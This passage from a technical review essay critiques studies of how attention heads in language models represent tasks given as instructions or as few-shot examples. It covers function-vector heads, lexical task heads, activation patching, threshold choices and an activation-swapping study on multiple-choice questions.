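In all four models, the example heads transfer better to instructions than the instruction heads do to examples, when each effect is measured as a share of what the setting's own heads achieve. The example heads reach 28 to 50% on instructions, while the instruction heads reach only 16 to 25% on examples. The instruction heads' raw effect on examples is larger than the example heads' raw effect on instructions in every model, but effects are larger on examples in general.

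Davidson and colleagues reject the explanation that effects are larger on examples, because the median score over all heads is higher for instructions. But those medians are around a thousandth of a percentage point or less, so they are weak evidence about the top heads. The accuracy of the mixed vectors is better evidence, but outputs recorded after examples may make stronger vectors regardless of which heads they come from.

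They also added both vectors to the same run. In three of the four models, this worked better than adding either vector alone, which suggests that the two contain different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both, so part of the benefit must come from making the intervention stronger. Combining the vectors had a clearer advantage when they tested each vector in the other style's setting, or intervened at the best layer for each model.

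### Heads whose outputs name the task

Yang and colleagues looked for shared heads by applying the logit lens to the output of each attention head. They found that some heads, which they call lexical task heads, promoted words that described the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 25 of layer 16 gave high scores to "cities" and "towns" both after "The capital city of Japan is" and after a list of countries and capitals. For questions about who makes a product, the same head promoted "companies".

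The examples are stronger evidence than the instructions here, because a head could copy "city" from "The capital city of Japan is" but not from the list "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". In the antonym task, head 22 of layer 13 favoured "opposite" and "reverse" after a list of pairs such as "narrow: wide", so some heads describe a relation and not only a type of answer.

Yang and colleagues found that, across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of the lexical task heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were common to both prompt styles. The comparable figure from Davidson and colleagues for the same model is 20%, if the 73% is the share of each style's heads that the other also has. Yang and colleagues collected the heads from prompts that the model answered correctly, which may raise the apparent agreement, as it seems to in arithmetic. Similar tasks also shared many of these heads, while unrelated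 tasks often used different ones.

They then used activation patching to test whether the heads function the same way in both prompt styles. They gave the model bare queries such as "Japan:", which it had answered wrongly, and replaced the heads' outputs with averages from successful prompts, multiplied by a scaling factor. Averages from instruction prompts and from example prompts had similar effects. Patching recovered 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task.

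A control used the averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency. Many of the same heads are active in that task, but their outputs from it didn't have the same effect on questions about capitals. The effect therefore depends on what the heads output, not just on whether they are active.

This control does not rule out that a patch from capitals works simply by promoting city names, because prompts about currencies call for the name of a currency. Once city names are promoted, "Japan" could be enough to make "Tokyo" the likely answer. In Yang and colleagues' decoded outputs for this task, the heads favour "cities" after the list of examples, while "capital" appears only after the instruction, which contains that word. A stricter control would use another task with the same type of answer, such as naming a country's largest city. For Australia, a patch that represents the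 task should produce Canberra when it comes from the capital task and Sydney when it comes from the largest-city task.

Arithmetic would be a good test for the same reason. Researchers could average the heads' outputs over addition lists such as "12, 31: 43; 50, 7: 57; 60, 14:", do the same for subtraction, and patch each average into a prompt containing only "44, 22:". If the model answered 66 after the addition patch and 22 after the subtraction patch, the type of answer couldn't explain the difference, because both tasks call for numbers.

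### A permissive threshold

Yang and colleagues call a head a lexical task head for a style if, on at least 10% of the prompts in that style, its ten highest-scoring words include at least one from a list they wrote for the task. Random words would almost never meet this standard, because ten random tokens from a vocabulary of about 128,000 would include one of the roughly 20 listed terms about 0.16% of the time.

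But heads don't promote words at random, and some matches probably have little to do with the task. The list for naming a park's country includes "nation". After a series of parks ending in "Gizilagaj National Park:", one head's top words were "federal", "national" and "nation", which may just echo the park's name. The list for naming the next item in a sequence includes "after", a word that already appears in one of the instructions, "The next item after seventeen is".

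The 10% threshold also makes "shared" a weak claim. A head counts as shared even if it names the task on only a tenth of the instruction prompts and a tenth of the example prompts. If the two were independent, it would name the task in both versions of a given problem only 1% of the time. Measuring that rate directly would be more informative.

In a sensitivity analysis, Yang and colleagues varied the number of matching words, the number of top words and the percentage of prompts, and found that stricter settings left fewer heads. The analysis didn't measure how much the two styles overlap, so we don't know whether the 73% would hold at a threshold of 50%. They acknowledge that their thresholds are heuristic and their word lists subjective. When they had three other language models write the lists, they found comparable heads.

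### Weaker activation on failed prompts

The same study uses these heads to explain why some prompts fail. Prompts that the model answered correctly activated more lexical task heads, and the heads' outputs were larger on average. In 14 of the 17 tasks, the number of active heads or the size of their outputs rose with accuracy as the researchers added examples to the prompt. The added examples could have raised accuracy and head activity separately. But when the researchers patched scaled-up averages of the heads' outputs from successful prompts into failed ones, the model answered some of them correctly. More of the heads that retrieve the answer then promoted the correct word.

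Scaling that pushes activations beyond their usual range can change an answer even if weak activation didn't cause the original failure. In a test with programming problems, strengthening the "Python" heads by a moderate factor switched the model from JavaScript to Python in 90% of completions, but a larger factor made it repeat the word "Python". Comparing the scaling factor that repairs a prompt with the natural difference in activation between successful and failed prompts would help show whether weak activation was the cause.

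Other failures occur because a list of examples may fit more than one task. Yang and colleagues asked the model to pick a number from a pair after seeing "[2, 5] → 2" and "[4, 3] → 4". They intended the rule to be "choose the even number", but "choose the first number" also fits. The model never chose the even number after seeing these examples, but did so 94% of the time when the examples fitted only the intended rule. An instruction to choose the even number and the ambiguous list are not really variants of one problem, so researchers have to check that the examples determine the task before they interpret a difference in activations.

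### How both results can hold

The two studies select heads by different properties. Davidson and colleagues use one list for all tasks, containing a fixed number of heads with the largest effect on the answer. Yang and colleagues make a separate list for each task, containing any number of heads whose outputs promote a word that describes the task. A head can have a large effect on the answer without promoting such a word, or the reverse.

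Yang and colleagues found that their lexical task heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were largely different from the top 20 function-vector heads. The uninformative prompts may explain part of this difference, because shuffled pairs of countries and capitals already show that the answer is a city. A head that promotes "cities" would then add little and get a low score.

So the model probably uses some heads for both styles and others for only one. The two studies don't establish how much each group contributes, since the lexical task heads recover as little as 10% of performance on some tasks. A fairer comparison would score all 1,024 heads with the same test for both styles. Researchers could patch each head's average from instructions into the prompt "Egypt:", do the same with its average from examples, and compare the two sets of scores. This wouldn't require a cut-off or a list of words,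 and both styles would start from the same uninformative prompt.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads without using uninformative prompts. It measures how far each head's outputs on a task deviate from what a model of average attention predicts. This takes one ordinary run per prompt, but a large deviation doesn't by itself show that a head affects the answer.

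### Questions about right and wrong options

In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and GLM-4-9B multiple-choice questions that asked either which options were correct or which were incorrect. These two kinds of question may not pose the same problem. The researchers ended each prompt with a new token that had no learned meaning and recorded the activations at that token. The activations for the two kinds of question were mixed together in the early layers, clearly separate in the middle layers and less separate in later layers.

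They then swapped these activations between the two versions of each question, at layers 11 to 20 in Qwen and 21 to 40 in GLM-4. Accuracy rose in all eight combinations of model, dataset and question type, by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points. The Jaccard overlap between the questions the model got right in each version rose by 1.2 to 5.3 points. Replacing the activations with zeros or random values disrupted the responses much more, while swapping the last ordinary token of the prompt changed little.

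Gao and colleagues conclude that logically equivalent objectives can produce distinct intermediate representations that affect the model's predictions. The swap changes predictions but doesn't seem to transfer the objective. If the swapped activations had contained the instruction to list incorrect options, a model asked for the correct option should have listed wrong ones, and its accuracy would have fallen sharply. The model could probably still use the original instruction from the earlier positions, which the researchers left unchanged. The effect may also depend on the token they added, since swapping an ordinary token did so little.

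The objectives also aren't equivalent in the sense that matters for prompt variants, because they don't share an input-output function. Suppose the options for 44 + 22 are 64, 65, 66 and 67. The right response is 66 if the prompt asks for the correct option, and 64, 65 and 67 if it asks for the incorrect ones. Each response determines the other, but they are different outputs. A model could compute 66 for both prompts and differ only in the last step. Or, when looking for incorrect options, it could rule out 65 and 67 without adding, because the sum of two even numbers is even. The activations should differ in either case.

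In preliminary work, Gao and colleagues also compared Chinese and English translations of the same instructions, which are closer to true variants. The two languages remained easy to tell apart in layers from early to deep. The researchers set this comparison aside because vocabulary and grammar could explain the separation, and they wanted a contrast that differed less in both. To study elimination without changing the output, they could have compared "Give the correct option" with "Rule out the incorrect options and give the one that remains".
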